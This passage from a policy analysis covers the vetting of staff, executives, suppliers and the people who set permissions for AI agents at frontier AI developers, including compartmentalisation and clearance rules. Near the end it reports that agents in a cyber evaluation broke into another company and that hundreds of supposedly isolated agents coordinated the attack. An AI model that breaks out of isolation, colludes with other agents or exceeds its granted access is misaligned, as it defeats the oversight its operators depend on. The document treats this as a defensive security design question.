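Whether the government should care about such a case is debatable. If OpenAI learned one of xAI's methods, xAI would lose a commercial advantage, but the method would stay in the United States. However, it might spread to a company with worse security. Vetting meant to protect national security should probably focus on foreign recipients and leave most disputes between American companies to the courts.

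Companies can do more when someone leaves. At ISL2, the developer would immediately end the person's access, recover its equipment, check that no confidential data remains in personal accounts and remind the person of any continuing duties. The separate agreements for each compartment at ISL3 would make those duties clearer by identifying which knowledge must stay secret, since former employees can't take care with information they don't realise is proprietary.

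Government vetting alone would add little protection after a researcher leaves. People with security clearances have a lifelong duty to protect classified information, but commercial training methods are not normally classified, so Congress would have to create a separate duty for former AI researchers. For example, it could require people who had held the most sensitive roles to report job offers from certain foreign companies for two years after leaving, or ban them from working for certain governments. US law already restricts the work some former intelligence employees can do for foreign governments.

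A narrow federal rule like this would be fairer than a general non-compete, since a researcher could still join any other American developer. But it would put some people off taking the job, particularly those who might want to return to their home country. That drawback would be easier to justify if the rule covered 50 researchers than if it covered 900.

Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about keeping research secret. He points out that quantitative trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour. Those firms do this without government clearances, but many of them can make departing staff wait months before joining a competitor, which a Californian developer generally can't do.

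### One codebase or nine compartments?

The number of researchers who need vetting depends heavily on how much each can see. An investigation carried by NDTV in November 2026 reported that OpenAI had stored most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to five people familiar with the company's practices.

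OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the shared repository didn't contain all its code, critical details of its models or their weights. Outsiders can't tell from this how many important methods a typical engineer could find in the shared repository.

A large, confusing codebase once offered some protection, because a thief could spend weeks looking for the valuable parts. AI agents can now do much of that searching. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. Vetting those employees would not have prevented this, because they had done nothing disloyal. The intruders would have found less if each account had given access to less of the code.

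Compartments reduce what one person, or one stolen account, can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional data researcher, Dr Chen, who needs to know how well another team's training recipe works with different kinds of data:

- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
- At ISL2, the other team's leader gives her a summary, because she doesn't need the recipe itself.
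- At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. It goes through a logged channel, and the first such transfer triggers an alert.
- At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked.
- At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. She applies through an administrative office, and the summary arrives on removable media under a two-person rule.

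Dr Chen gets a summary at every level from ISL2 upwards, but she would presumably wait longer for it at each higher level. She might also miss an idea she would have had if she had seen the full recipe, and that loss is harder to measure than the delay.

If an internal AI assistant can search every compartment, a researcher may be able to get restricted code by asking it for help with a related problem. The assistant should have no more access than the person using it.

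Dividing research into compartments changes the need for vetting. Suppose 900 researchers share one codebase that contains nine equally valuable training methods. Any researcher could take all nine. The company then divides the researchers into nine compartments of 100 people, each with access to one method. Twenty of the 900 also have access to a second compartment because their work combines two methods.

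| | One shared codebase | Nine compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Methods one disloyal researcher could take | 9 | 1, or 2 for the 20 people with double access |
| Smallest group that could take all nine | 1 person | 5 people |
| Researchers who need deep vetting if losing one method is tolerable but losing two is not | 900 | 20 |
| Researchers who need deep vetting if one particular method is critical | 900 | Up to 120 |
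| Researchers who need deep vetting if every method is critical | 900 | 900 |

The figure of 120 includes the 100 people in the critical compartment and up to 20 with double access. It assumes that losing two ordinary methods would still be intolerable. Administrators who can open every compartment would need vetting as well.

The codebase is shared by 900 people, any of whom could take all nine methods. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, as assumed earlier, there is about a 59 percent chance that at least one of them is. Vetting all 900 would reduce that to about 36 percent, assuming again that it catches half of those who are disloyal.

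With compartments and no vetting, there would still be a 59 percent chance of at least one disloyal researcher, but that person could probably take only one method. The chance that at least one of the 20 people with double access is disloyal would be about 2 percent, and vetting those 20 would reduce it to about 1 percent. In this example, dividing the code protects the methods far more than vetting everyone who uses it.

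The last row of the table is the main reason for caution. If the theft of any one method would cause grave harm, compartments limit the damage from each theft but don't reduce the number of people who need vetting. Smaller compartments don't change this, because even ten people need vetting if they know a secret that important.

More than twenty people may also need double access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI researchers often need to combine insights from different areas. If 300 of the 900 had to work in two compartments, the company would need to vet 300 people even if no single method was critical. It could reduce that number by sharing summaries, as in Dr Chen's case, but some research would suffer.

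A list of current permissions would not show what researchers learned in earlier roles at the company. A researcher who has worked in four compartments over five years may have access to only one today, but she could probably still explain the main ideas from the other three. At ISL5, moves between the most sensitive compartments would be rare and would require a formal review, sometimes with a cooling-off period. Even a developer with looser rules should record which compartments each researcher has worked in, and arrange any necessary vetting before a transfer gives her knowledge of more methods than an unvetted person should have.

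## Do executives and directors need vetting?

Even a chief executive who never opens a model file can tell an engineer to copy one, so a government should vet the chief executive and the head of security of a frontier developer. It does not need to vet most directors if the company does not give them access to its most valuable secrets.

### What leaders can do without a password

Leaders work through other people, so a list of computer permissions reveals little about the harm they could do. They have four main powers:

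- Ordering a transfer: a chief executive can have the weights sent to a new data centre, a business partner or an overseas office. Two-person control may not help, because both approvers would think they were following a legitimate instruction.
- Waiving a control: she can exempt a team from a limit on outgoing data because a launch is late.
- Choosing the guards: she can appoint a weak head of security, or dismiss a good one who asks awkward questions.
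- Disclosing plans: she knows what the company will build next and which methods look promising. Her job includes talking to investors, customers and foreign officials, so a conversation that gives away too much looks like any other meeting.

Executives and directors could do grave and irreversible harm, and some of the controls that might prevent it depend on them. For example, RAND recommends that an executive approve each full copy of the weights. The employer's background check is also weakest for its leaders, because the people who would investigate the chief executive work for her.

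A single director has much less power than the chief executive. Directors can't normally give orders to staff, and each has one vote on the board. They do see confidential plans, but the company can decide how much technical detail to put in the board papers. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to replace the chief executive would need to recruit a majority of the directors, unless one shareholder has enough votes to replace the board.

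### Key management personnel

The operating manual of the National Industrial Security Program (32 CFR part 117) already governs the vetting of leaders at US companies that do classified work. It applies specifically to key management personnel, meaning the senior managers, directors and major owners who can influence how the company is run or how it performs classified contracts.

Three officials must hold clearances at the same level as the company, according to eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*:

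- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the site's operations. He must stay fully informed about its classified work and can't hand accountability to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer supervises the security measures.
- The insider threat program senior official runs the programme for detecting disloyal or careless staff.

One employee can fill more than one of these posts. All three officials must be US citizens, except in exceptional circumstances.

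The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears most defence contractors, requires a clearance for a contractor's senior management official. In a corporation, this is usually the chief executive or president, according to DCSA's *Small Business FCL Briefing* (2024). DCSA also requires a clearance for the chair of the board, or for a majority of the directors if there is no chair.

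For everyone else on the list, the agency can either require a clearance or let the company formally exclude the person from classified information. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution and sends the agency a copy. In the standard wording, the board affirms that the person "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" all classified information disclosed to the company, and that the person's position wouldn't let them harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

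The second part is harder to meet. An ordinary director with one vote in nine might meet it, but a founder who can dismiss the manager of the classified project could not. A partial version lets someone with a Secret clearance keep their position while the company withholds Top Secret material from them.

If the government refuses to clear one of the three required officials, the company must replace that official or give up its classified work. DCSA won't issue a final clearance to a company until all its essential managers have theirs, according to DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021). A company that already has a clearance must keep those managers cleared, under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. If it doesn't, the agency can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops it from winning new classified contracts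 but may let it finish existing ones. The agency can also revoke the clearance, and the company must then return or dispose of all its classified material.

When a cleared company changes its chief executive, the new one can start work before the investigation ends if the board temporarily excludes him from classified information and a cleared employee takes over his security duties. But a cleared person must always fill each of the two security posts.

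Joining this system is voluntary, but a company needs a sponsor, just as an individual does, so a frontier developer couldn't join only to have its leaders checked. DCSA's handbook says that needing background investigations is not enough to qualify.

### Who would be cleared at an invented company?

Larkfield is an imaginary frontier developer that wants a Top Secret contract. It has a founder who is also chief executive, a chief scientist, a security chief and a board of nine. The directors are the founder, an independent chair, a foreign investor's nominee and six others. Everyone except the nominee is a US citizen, and nobody holds a majority of the shares.

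The investor has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company. In this situation a security control agreement may be enough to manage the foreign influence, according to eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The agreement requires at least one outside director, who must be a cleared US citizen living in the country, with no previous involvement with the company or the investor. None of Larkfield's directors qualifies, so one of the six gives up his seat. (Larkfield could also add a tenth.)

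| Person | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive | Cleared | He is the senior management official |
| Security chief | Cleared | She fills both security posts |
| Chair of the board | Cleared | DCSA requires it |
| Chief scientist | Probably cleared | She directs the classified research, so the board couldn't truthfully exclude her |
| Foreign investor's nominee | Excluded | He keeps his seat and vote but sees nothing classified |
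| Five ordinary directors | Excluded, if DCSA agrees | They don't need classified information and can't run the contract |
| Sixth ordinary director | Replaced by a cleared outside director | The agreement requires an outsider |

Larkfield would have five cleared leaders and six excluded ones. Without a chair, it would need five cleared directors instead of three, for a total of seven cleared leaders.

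If DCSA refuses the founder a clearance, Larkfield can't solve the problem by giving a cleared deputy the title of senior management official, because the deputy would need real authority over the company's operations. The founder could move to another job, perhaps in charge of products, and the board could formally exclude him from access to classified information, but that would be hard to justify if everyone still treated him as the boss. Larkfield could also turn down the contract and keep selling chatbots under the founder.

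The agreement would also give Larkfield a permanent board committee called the government security committee, normally made up of the outside director and the founder. Its chair must agree before management appoints or replaces the facility security officer. If the outside director were chair, the founder couldn't replace that officer with a friend without the director's agreement. Frontier developers should copy this arrangement even if they never do classified work, since it limits one of a leader's most dangerous powers without investigating anybody.

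Exclusion in its present form is less useful to AI developers because it covers only classified information. Larkfield's excluded directors could still ask for the company's commercial weights or its unpublished training methods. A version for AI developers would have to name those assets and stop excluded directors from ordering staff to waive a control.

### Former spies in the boardroom

Developers have brought in people who once held high-level clearances. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic launched a national security advisory council in August 2025. Its members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency.

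Directors who have held security clearances may notice an approach by a foreign intelligence service that other directors would miss. But the government investigated them for earlier jobs, and those investigations did not vet the chief executive or the other directors. Clearances also go out of date. Under DCSA's process, an essential manager who has gone more than 24 months without one must fill in the full questionnaire again.

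An advisory council has even less effect on the risk from leaders. The company chooses the council's members, who can advise the chief executive but can't overrule her.

AI companies have begun to hire counterintelligence specialists, often for $200,000 to $500,000 a year. These specialists can warn an executive about a new acquaintance, but the executive is free to ignore them. "Security teams don't have a veto," the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters.

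### Leaders as targets

Senior executives are often too rich to bribe, so a foreign intelligence service may have more success with friendship, blackmail or threats. Their movements are also easier to predict than an engineer's, since they speak at conferences and appear in the news. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who now works for the consultancy Control Risks, teaches executives to recognise planned approaches that look like chance meetings at a gym or coffee shop.

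Many boards may not take seriously the risk of a spy targeting an executive. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90 percent of the companies he knows ignore it. That is one man's impression, but it fits the fact that explicit counterintelligence jobs at frontier developers are only a few years old.

An engineer is accused of planting a recorder in an OpenAI executive conference room, where someone could learn about many projects without access to any code. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November. If the allegation is true, an employee targeted the company's leaders, so vetting the leaders would not have helped.

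The vetting of executives drew much more attention after the board of the chip maker Nvidia opened an independent investigation on 8 November 2026. Press reports had said that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The board had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Investigating Reports that CEO Jensen Huang Was Targeted by Chinese Intelligence* (2026). Huang supported the investigation.

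On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the board appointed its first chair. Nvidia gave no reason in the announcement. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) places the resignation after the apology and the start of the inquiry, but that doesn't prove that either caused it.

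The spying claims are allegations. The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded that a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers was passing information to Beijing, and that officials believed she had a relationship with Huang. The claims about her rest on those reports and on unnamed officials, according to The Tech Portal's *Nvidia board opens investigation after reports that CEO Jensen Huang was targeted* (2026). Beijing dismissed them as "groundless speculation", and Nvidia had earlier described the contacts as ordinary dealings with a customer. No confirmed fact shows that anyone coerced Huang or that he gave away a secret.

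NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Under Investigation* summarises press reports that policymakers in the Trump administration received an intelligence memo about the relationship in the spring. If so, the government had the kind of information that vetting is supposed to find, and had it several months before the board opened its inquiry. A vetting law would therefore need to specify whom officials must tell when the person at risk runs the company. The chair of the board or a cleared outside director would be a sensible choice.

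Vetting can make blackmail harder, because an executive who has already told investigators about an affair or a debt has less reason to fear a blackmailer exposing it to them. She may still fear her family or the newspapers finding out. The government would also hold a file of her secrets, which hackers could steal. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

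### Could a government use vetting to choose a company's leaders?

A government that can refuse a chief executive's security clearance has some influence over who runs the company. That influence is limited today because the company can give up classified work and keep its leader. If Congress made vetting compulsory at every frontier developer, the company would lose that option, and an official could end a chief executive's career in frontier AI by refusing to approve her.

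The best-known warning is the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which employed him as a consultant, suspended his clearance. After a hearing of about four weeks in 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire.

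The government had genuine security concerns about Oppenheimer. He had communist friends and relatives, and he admitted lying to wartime security officers about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union. But officials had known about most of this when they renewed his clearance in 1947. The 1954 charges also included his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb, which was a policy view. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

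Oppenheimer had a hearing and lawyers, but these formal rights were not enough to protect him. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who lacked the clearances to see some of the evidence.

A more recent example comes from the technology industry. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. In his memorandum, Trump accused Krebs of suppressing lawful speech and also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

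The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 showed how a policy disagreement with a developer can become a security matter, even though it wasn't about anyone's clearance. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier shouldn't set limits on military operations. After the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

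Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. If the chief executive had needed government approval to do his job, officials would have had a quieter way to pressure the company. He might also have found retaliation much harder to prove, because a refusal based on secret intelligence gives a judge less to examine than a public order does.

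Political favour could also make vetting too lenient. On 8 November a reporter asked Trump whether he wished he had acted when he was briefed on intelligence about spying. Trump replied by calling Huang, who served on his council of science advisers, "an honorable guy". An official who works for the president might hesitate to refuse someone the president has just praised.

### Are appeals and exclusion enough?

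Executive Orders 10865 and 12968 let people challenge the denial or revocation of a clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. A contractor's employee receives a statement of reasons, and can reply to it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. This protects against mistakes and forces the government to put its case in writing.

An appeal may be far too slow for a chief executive. Price (2026), an administrative judge, ruled on the case of a man who applied for a clearance in November 2021. The government sent him its statement of reasons in March 2023, and the judge denied him the clearance in May 2026. One case can't show how long appeals usually take, but a company could hardly leave its top job in doubt for four and a half years. The board would probably replace a chief executive who was refused clearance long before her appeal was decided.

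The right to appeal doesn't cover the withdrawal of temporary eligibility, which the government can grant during an investigation and take away if it finds worrying information. If the person who loses it is one of the officials the company must have cleared, the company has to remove them from the post or lose its own temporary eligibility. This would matter most in the first year of an AI vetting scheme, when nearly every leader might be waiting for a final decision.

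Courts offer limited help to people denied a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and judges have since been reluctant to second-guess such decisions themselves.

Exclusion protects directors better than it protects chief executives. At Larkfield, six of the eleven leaders could keep their positions without any government judgement about their character. But DCSA decides whether to accept each exclusion, so a hostile administration could require clearances for directors whom a friendly one would allow to be excluded. A founder who insists on running the company cannot be excluded, because the rule requires its most senior manager to be cleared.

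Neither protection is enough for a compulsory scheme. A better design would separate a leader's job from her power over the protected assets. If the government refused to clear her, two vetted colleagues would take over decisions about moving model weights and waiving controls, and she could no longer dismiss the head of security. The board would decide whether she stayed as chief executive, and the law would forbid officials from demanding her removal. She would get written reasons for the refusal and could appeal to a panel whose members the president couldn't dismiss. The panel would have to decide within, say, 90 days.

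Some risk would remain, because a chief executive who was refused clearance would still control pay and promotion and could pressure the colleagues who had taken over her powers. A founder with a majority of the votes could replace the directors meant to restrain her, so the board's security committee would need members she couldn't remove alone. If the government had strong evidence that the chief executive was working for a foreign intelligence service, it could still prosecute her or ask a court to remove her, and it would have to show that evidence to a judge.

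## Who would a list of job titles miss?

A list of job titles would miss many people who could steal a frontier developer's secrets. Some work for other companies, and others have access that their titles don't suggest. The chief executive's assistant, for example, may read all her email and send instructions in her name, but few people would think to list that job with the engineers who copy model weights. A vetting rule should cover anyone who can reach a protected asset, whatever their title or employer.

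Such a rule needn't make the vetted group much larger. Many support staff and outsiders have more access than their work requires, and the company can often remove the excess for less than the cost of an investigation.

### Seven groups with unexpected access

| Group | Route to the company's secrets | Cheaper protection | Government vetting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-provider engineers | Read weights from the memory of machines they run | Confidential computing, with keys that only the AI developer controls | Yes, until the hardware can keep them out |
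| Data-centre technicians | Remove a disk or attach a device to a server | Encrypted disks, locked racks, a skilled escort | Only if they work alone |
| Hardware suppliers | Alter a part before delivery | Tamper-evident packaging, inspection of samples | Only for people who sign firmware |
| Guards and cleaners | Enter empty rooms, photograph whiteboards, plant a recorder | Restricted rooms, escorts, regular searches | Only for guards who could secretly let someone in |
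| Outside evaluators | Use models without safeguards, learn about unreleased abilities | Limited accounts, testing on the developer's premises | Same rule as for staff evaluators |
| Executive assistants | Read leaders' messages, give orders in their names | Separate approval for transfers, no technical secrets in email | Usually not |
| IT support | Take over a laptop or reset a login | Physical security keys, a second person for sensitive accounts | Yes, if they can still take over those accounts alone |

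Cloud engineers are the hardest group to exclude because their employer, the cloud provider, owns the machines, and on ordinary servers they can be as dangerous as the developer's own administrators. The provider could assign a small team to the servers that hold frontier models. The government would then need to vet a few dozen engineers instead of everyone who runs the cloud.

Escorting technicians is better than vetting them. Suppose a maintenance firm sends 60 people to a data centre each year, for a total of 1,000 hours. One full-time escort could supervise them all if their visits didn't overlap, whereas vetting would require the government to investigate all 60 and every replacement the firm hired. But an escort who didn't understand the equipment well enough to tell a memory module from an interception device would offer little protection.

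Vetting individuals is even less practical for hardware suppliers, since thousands of people in several countries may help make one server. The developer can instead inspect samples and hide its identity from the factory, so that nobody there knows which machines are worth tampering with.

Some outsiders get access because they are good at breaking into computer systems. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its own teams to test its defences. According to NDTV, Cathedral had said days earlier that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records.

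A tester who finds a route to the weights can use it until the company closes it, even though nobody gave her permission to handle them. Developers could reduce this risk by using dummy weights in most tests. Testers who must work on the real systems should face the same vetting as employees with equivalent access.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company told the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident who joined the company in July 2025. He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and has pleaded not guilty. The case has not gone to trial.

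The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* relays the FBI's account of the criminal complaint, which alleges that Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in the room but used an internal productivity tool to ask about room capacities, meeting calendars, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. Someone allegedly used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build and hide a recorder. The complaint doesn't accuse her of an offence or claim that she wrote the prompts, according to News' *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest* (2026).

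The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. Prosecutors say security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification.

In later court filings, prosecutors identified the productivity tool as Codex, an OpenAI product, and said he had asked it about company meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. They also claimed to have found more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. They alleged that he had sorted the files by date and renamed them by content, and that some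 had AI-generated transcripts (reported from the filing in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), whose headline treats him as guilty).

According to the prosecutors' dates, the recorder was behind the television for only about two days. If the 160-hour figure is right, most of the recordings must have been made elsewhere or earlier. OpenAI's search may therefore have found the device well after the first meeting was recorded.

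Prosecutors have also described contacts with the Saudi government. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports their claim that a member of the royal family repeatedly urged Alfozan to join a Saudi AI venture, and that he wanted to wait until his OpenAI stock vested. His lawyers deny that he had covert ties to the government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. According to La Nación's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, they say he bought his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the bug, so that the family could spend his paternity leave there.

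On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, but possessing such material doesn't by itself prove theft. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

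### Would a role-based rule have covered him?

A rule limited to people who handle weights would probably have missed Alfozan. He worked on the product team, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Aschenbrenner's proposal to vet all research staff would probably have missed him too. Harris and Harris would have vetted him along with everyone else on their project. The broad description in *AI Security Priorities* would have included him if he handled proprietary code, as most product engineers do.

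Even a rule based on access would have covered him only if it counted access to the conference room. According to prosecutors, he needed little more than a building pass, information about meetings and a few minutes alone with the television. Many employees could probably have done the same, and a cleaner might not have needed to look up the meetings. Vetting everyone with that opportunity could mean vetting most people who enter the building.

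Restricting access to the room would be much cheaper. The company could admit only named people, put a camera at the door and search the room before sensitive meetings. It could also stop internal tools from showing executives' calendars to staff who don't need them. These measures would work against visitors and cleaners as well as engineers, and would be worthwhile even if a jury acquitted Alfozan, because OpenAI did find a recorder.

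It is also unclear what vetting Alfozan would have revealed. He had lived in California since 2015 and held degrees from MIT and Berkeley, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Continuous vetting might have picked up his contacts with Saudi officials, but some of these were hardly secret: Antena 3 reports that the communications minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco. An investigator could have asked him to declare and explain such contacts. Refusing him a job because of them would have required judging him a risk, and a Saudi engineer can know powerful people in Saudi Arabia without spying for them.

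### Who would sponsor a supplier's staff?

The draft SL5 standard adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, in which two controls deal with people outside the company:

- PS-7 covers external providers. The company must set personnel security requirements for them, monitor whether they comply and have them report when someone with a badge, login or system privileges leaves or changes jobs.
- SA-21 covers outside developers, meaning the people who build a protected system or part of it. They must have the right access authorisations and meet any extra screening criteria that the company sets.

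An AI developer could put these requirements in its contracts. A cloud provider would have to screen the engineers who run the protected servers, and a software supplier would have to screen the programmers whose code runs beside the weights. The contracts should also cover subcontractors, or a supplier could pass the work to unscreened people. But suppliers, like the developer, can't search intelligence files.

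Government vetting requires a sponsor. Cloud engineers who maintain a commercial model lack one for the same reason as the researchers who train it. The AI developer can sponsor them only if it holds a clearance and has subcontracted part of a classified contract to the cloud provider.

A vetting law could divide the task between the companies and a federal agency. The developer would list the positions at its suppliers that give access to protected assets, and each supplier would name the people in them. The agency would sponsor and investigate those people, then tell both companies only whether each person was eligible, which would keep private details from the developer. One decision could cover an engineer who works on servers for two developers.

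Suppliers would need time to reassign people who failed vetting. A large cloud provider could move an engineer to other servers, but a small cleaning firm with one client might have to dismiss its employee. That is another good reason to escort cleaners instead of vetting them. Engineers who provide overnight support from other countries would be harder to investigate, because US officials may not be able to check foreign records. The provider might have to keep those engineers off the protected servers.

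### People who give AI agents their permissions

AI agents are systems that use access granted by people to carry out a series of actions on a computer, such as writing code, testing it and moving files. Government vetting methods such as interviewing former neighbours and checking finances don't work on software, so developers have to rely on testing, monitoring and strict limits on what an agent can do.

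Vetting is also relevant to the people who set limits on what AI agents can access. Suppose an engineer can't open the weights but can edit the permissions of an agent that maintains the storage system. He could give the agent access to the weights and tell it to copy them. He should be vetted like the privileged administrators who could grant themselves the same access, even if his title is "productivity engineer". Someone who can only give the agent instructions may be just as dangerous if the agent already has access to the weights and doesn't check who is asking.

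One person who sets the permissions for a large group of AI agents could expose more systems than a single human recruit could reach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The incident also shows that vetting that person isn't enough, because a loyal engineer can still give agents too much access by mistake. A second person should approve any change that lets an agent reach weights or sensitive research, and the agent should not be able to give that approval.

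## How does the security level decide who is vetted?

The security level defines which attackers a developer must be able to stop, and so largely determines whom it should vet and whether it needs a government's help. A company that only has to keep out criminals can probably check its own staff, but one that has to stop a foreign intelligence service must assume that the service will try to recruit an insider and that a commercial check may miss that person.

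Under RAND's advice, the vetted group for model weights mostly shrinks as the security level rises, because fewer people can reach the weights. Those who still can face closer checks. But the draft SL5 standard would move much of a developer's research into guarded rooms, and its rule for entering those rooms could make the vetted group larger than before.

### RAND's demands at each level

Each of RAND's security levels includes everything from the levels below it. In RAND's 2024 report, the personnel measures at WSL1 and WSL2 are mostly training, along with drills that identify careless employees, and vetting starts at WSL3.

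| Level | Who can reach the weights | Main personnel measures |
|---|---|---|
| WSL3 | Up to 170 people, many of them only through restricted software | Background checks for all employees, screening every six months for people with access to weights, an insider-threat programme, a way for staff to report security risks |
| WSL4 | People working through special hardware that limits how much data comes out | A reliability programme for people with direct access, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors and others with influence |
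| WSL5 | People on a completely isolated network, always under supervision | Protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret intelligence material, personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |

An employer could carry out every measure at WSL3 without government help, since the typical insider at that level is a disgruntled employee rather than a spy. RAND also recommends hiring an elite outside team to attack the company's systems, including with the methods an insider would use.

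At WSL4 the attacker is a state, and this is the first level at which vetting covers people the developer doesn't employ, such as investors. Investors never handle the weights but may be able to influence the people who do. RAND also recommends that the developer treat the details of its weight security as sensitive information. The engineers who designed those protections would then have information worth stealing, even if they had no access to the model.

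Because the attacker is now a state, WSL4 is the sensible point for government vetting to start.

RAND's wording for WSL5, the highest level, is more ambiguous. A developer that took RAND's comparison with Top Secret intelligence material literally would admit only people with a clearance and approval for that material, and only a government can give those. But "equivalent" could allow a private substitute. RAND also wants everyone who enters the protected area to be supervised, even people who have passed every check.

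These upper levels have less expert support than WSL1 and WSL2, which RAND's experts largely agreed on. Some thought the WSL3 measures were enough against every attacker, which would make government vetting unnecessary for protecting weights. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In that case, vetting wouldn't stop a top-priority operation, though it could still stop some of the many lesser ones that states run.

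### Where developers stand now

In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's security level 3. Thiergart's May 2025 estimate was slightly lower, with most developers finishing level 2. Both are judgements by people who work on the subject, not published audits.

A broad estimate like this is weak evidence about vetting. An outsider might reasonably place a company with excellent access controls near level 3 even if it doesn't rescreen its weights team every six months. RAND's levels also describe particular systems, so a company can protect its weights at level 3 and its chat channels much less well. RAND has a separate set of levels for algorithmic insights, and it thought most frontier developers might already be using the measures at the lower ones.

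No published estimate places a developer at level 5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of that level, and developers on their present course will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The institute, a think tank, has an interest in the matter because Philip Reiner, its chief executive in 2025, co-leads the SL5 Task Force.

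The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automated AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A company that waited for the decision before investigating several hundred people could miss the six-month target because of vetting alone, so developers would have to vet people for level 5 while still working at a lower level.

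### What the SL5 draft would build

The draft's six listed authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a contributor who appears only as Guy. Their task force started in March 2025. It had about 40 members that May, according to Thiergart, and its technical track alone had 100 people when the draft came out in March 2026. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but being listed there doesn't mean they endorse the text.

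Version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, and presents them as additions to the NIST catalogue of security controls. Each developer would decide which of its models are dangerous enough to need this protection, and the draft calls these "covered models". It also protects research and software that could help an enemy build a similar model.

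Its design has one secure area inside another:

- The SL5 Network is a computer network with no connection to the outside world. Developers would use it for training, research and internal use of covered models. It can link several sites, including an ordinary city office, through encrypted lines.
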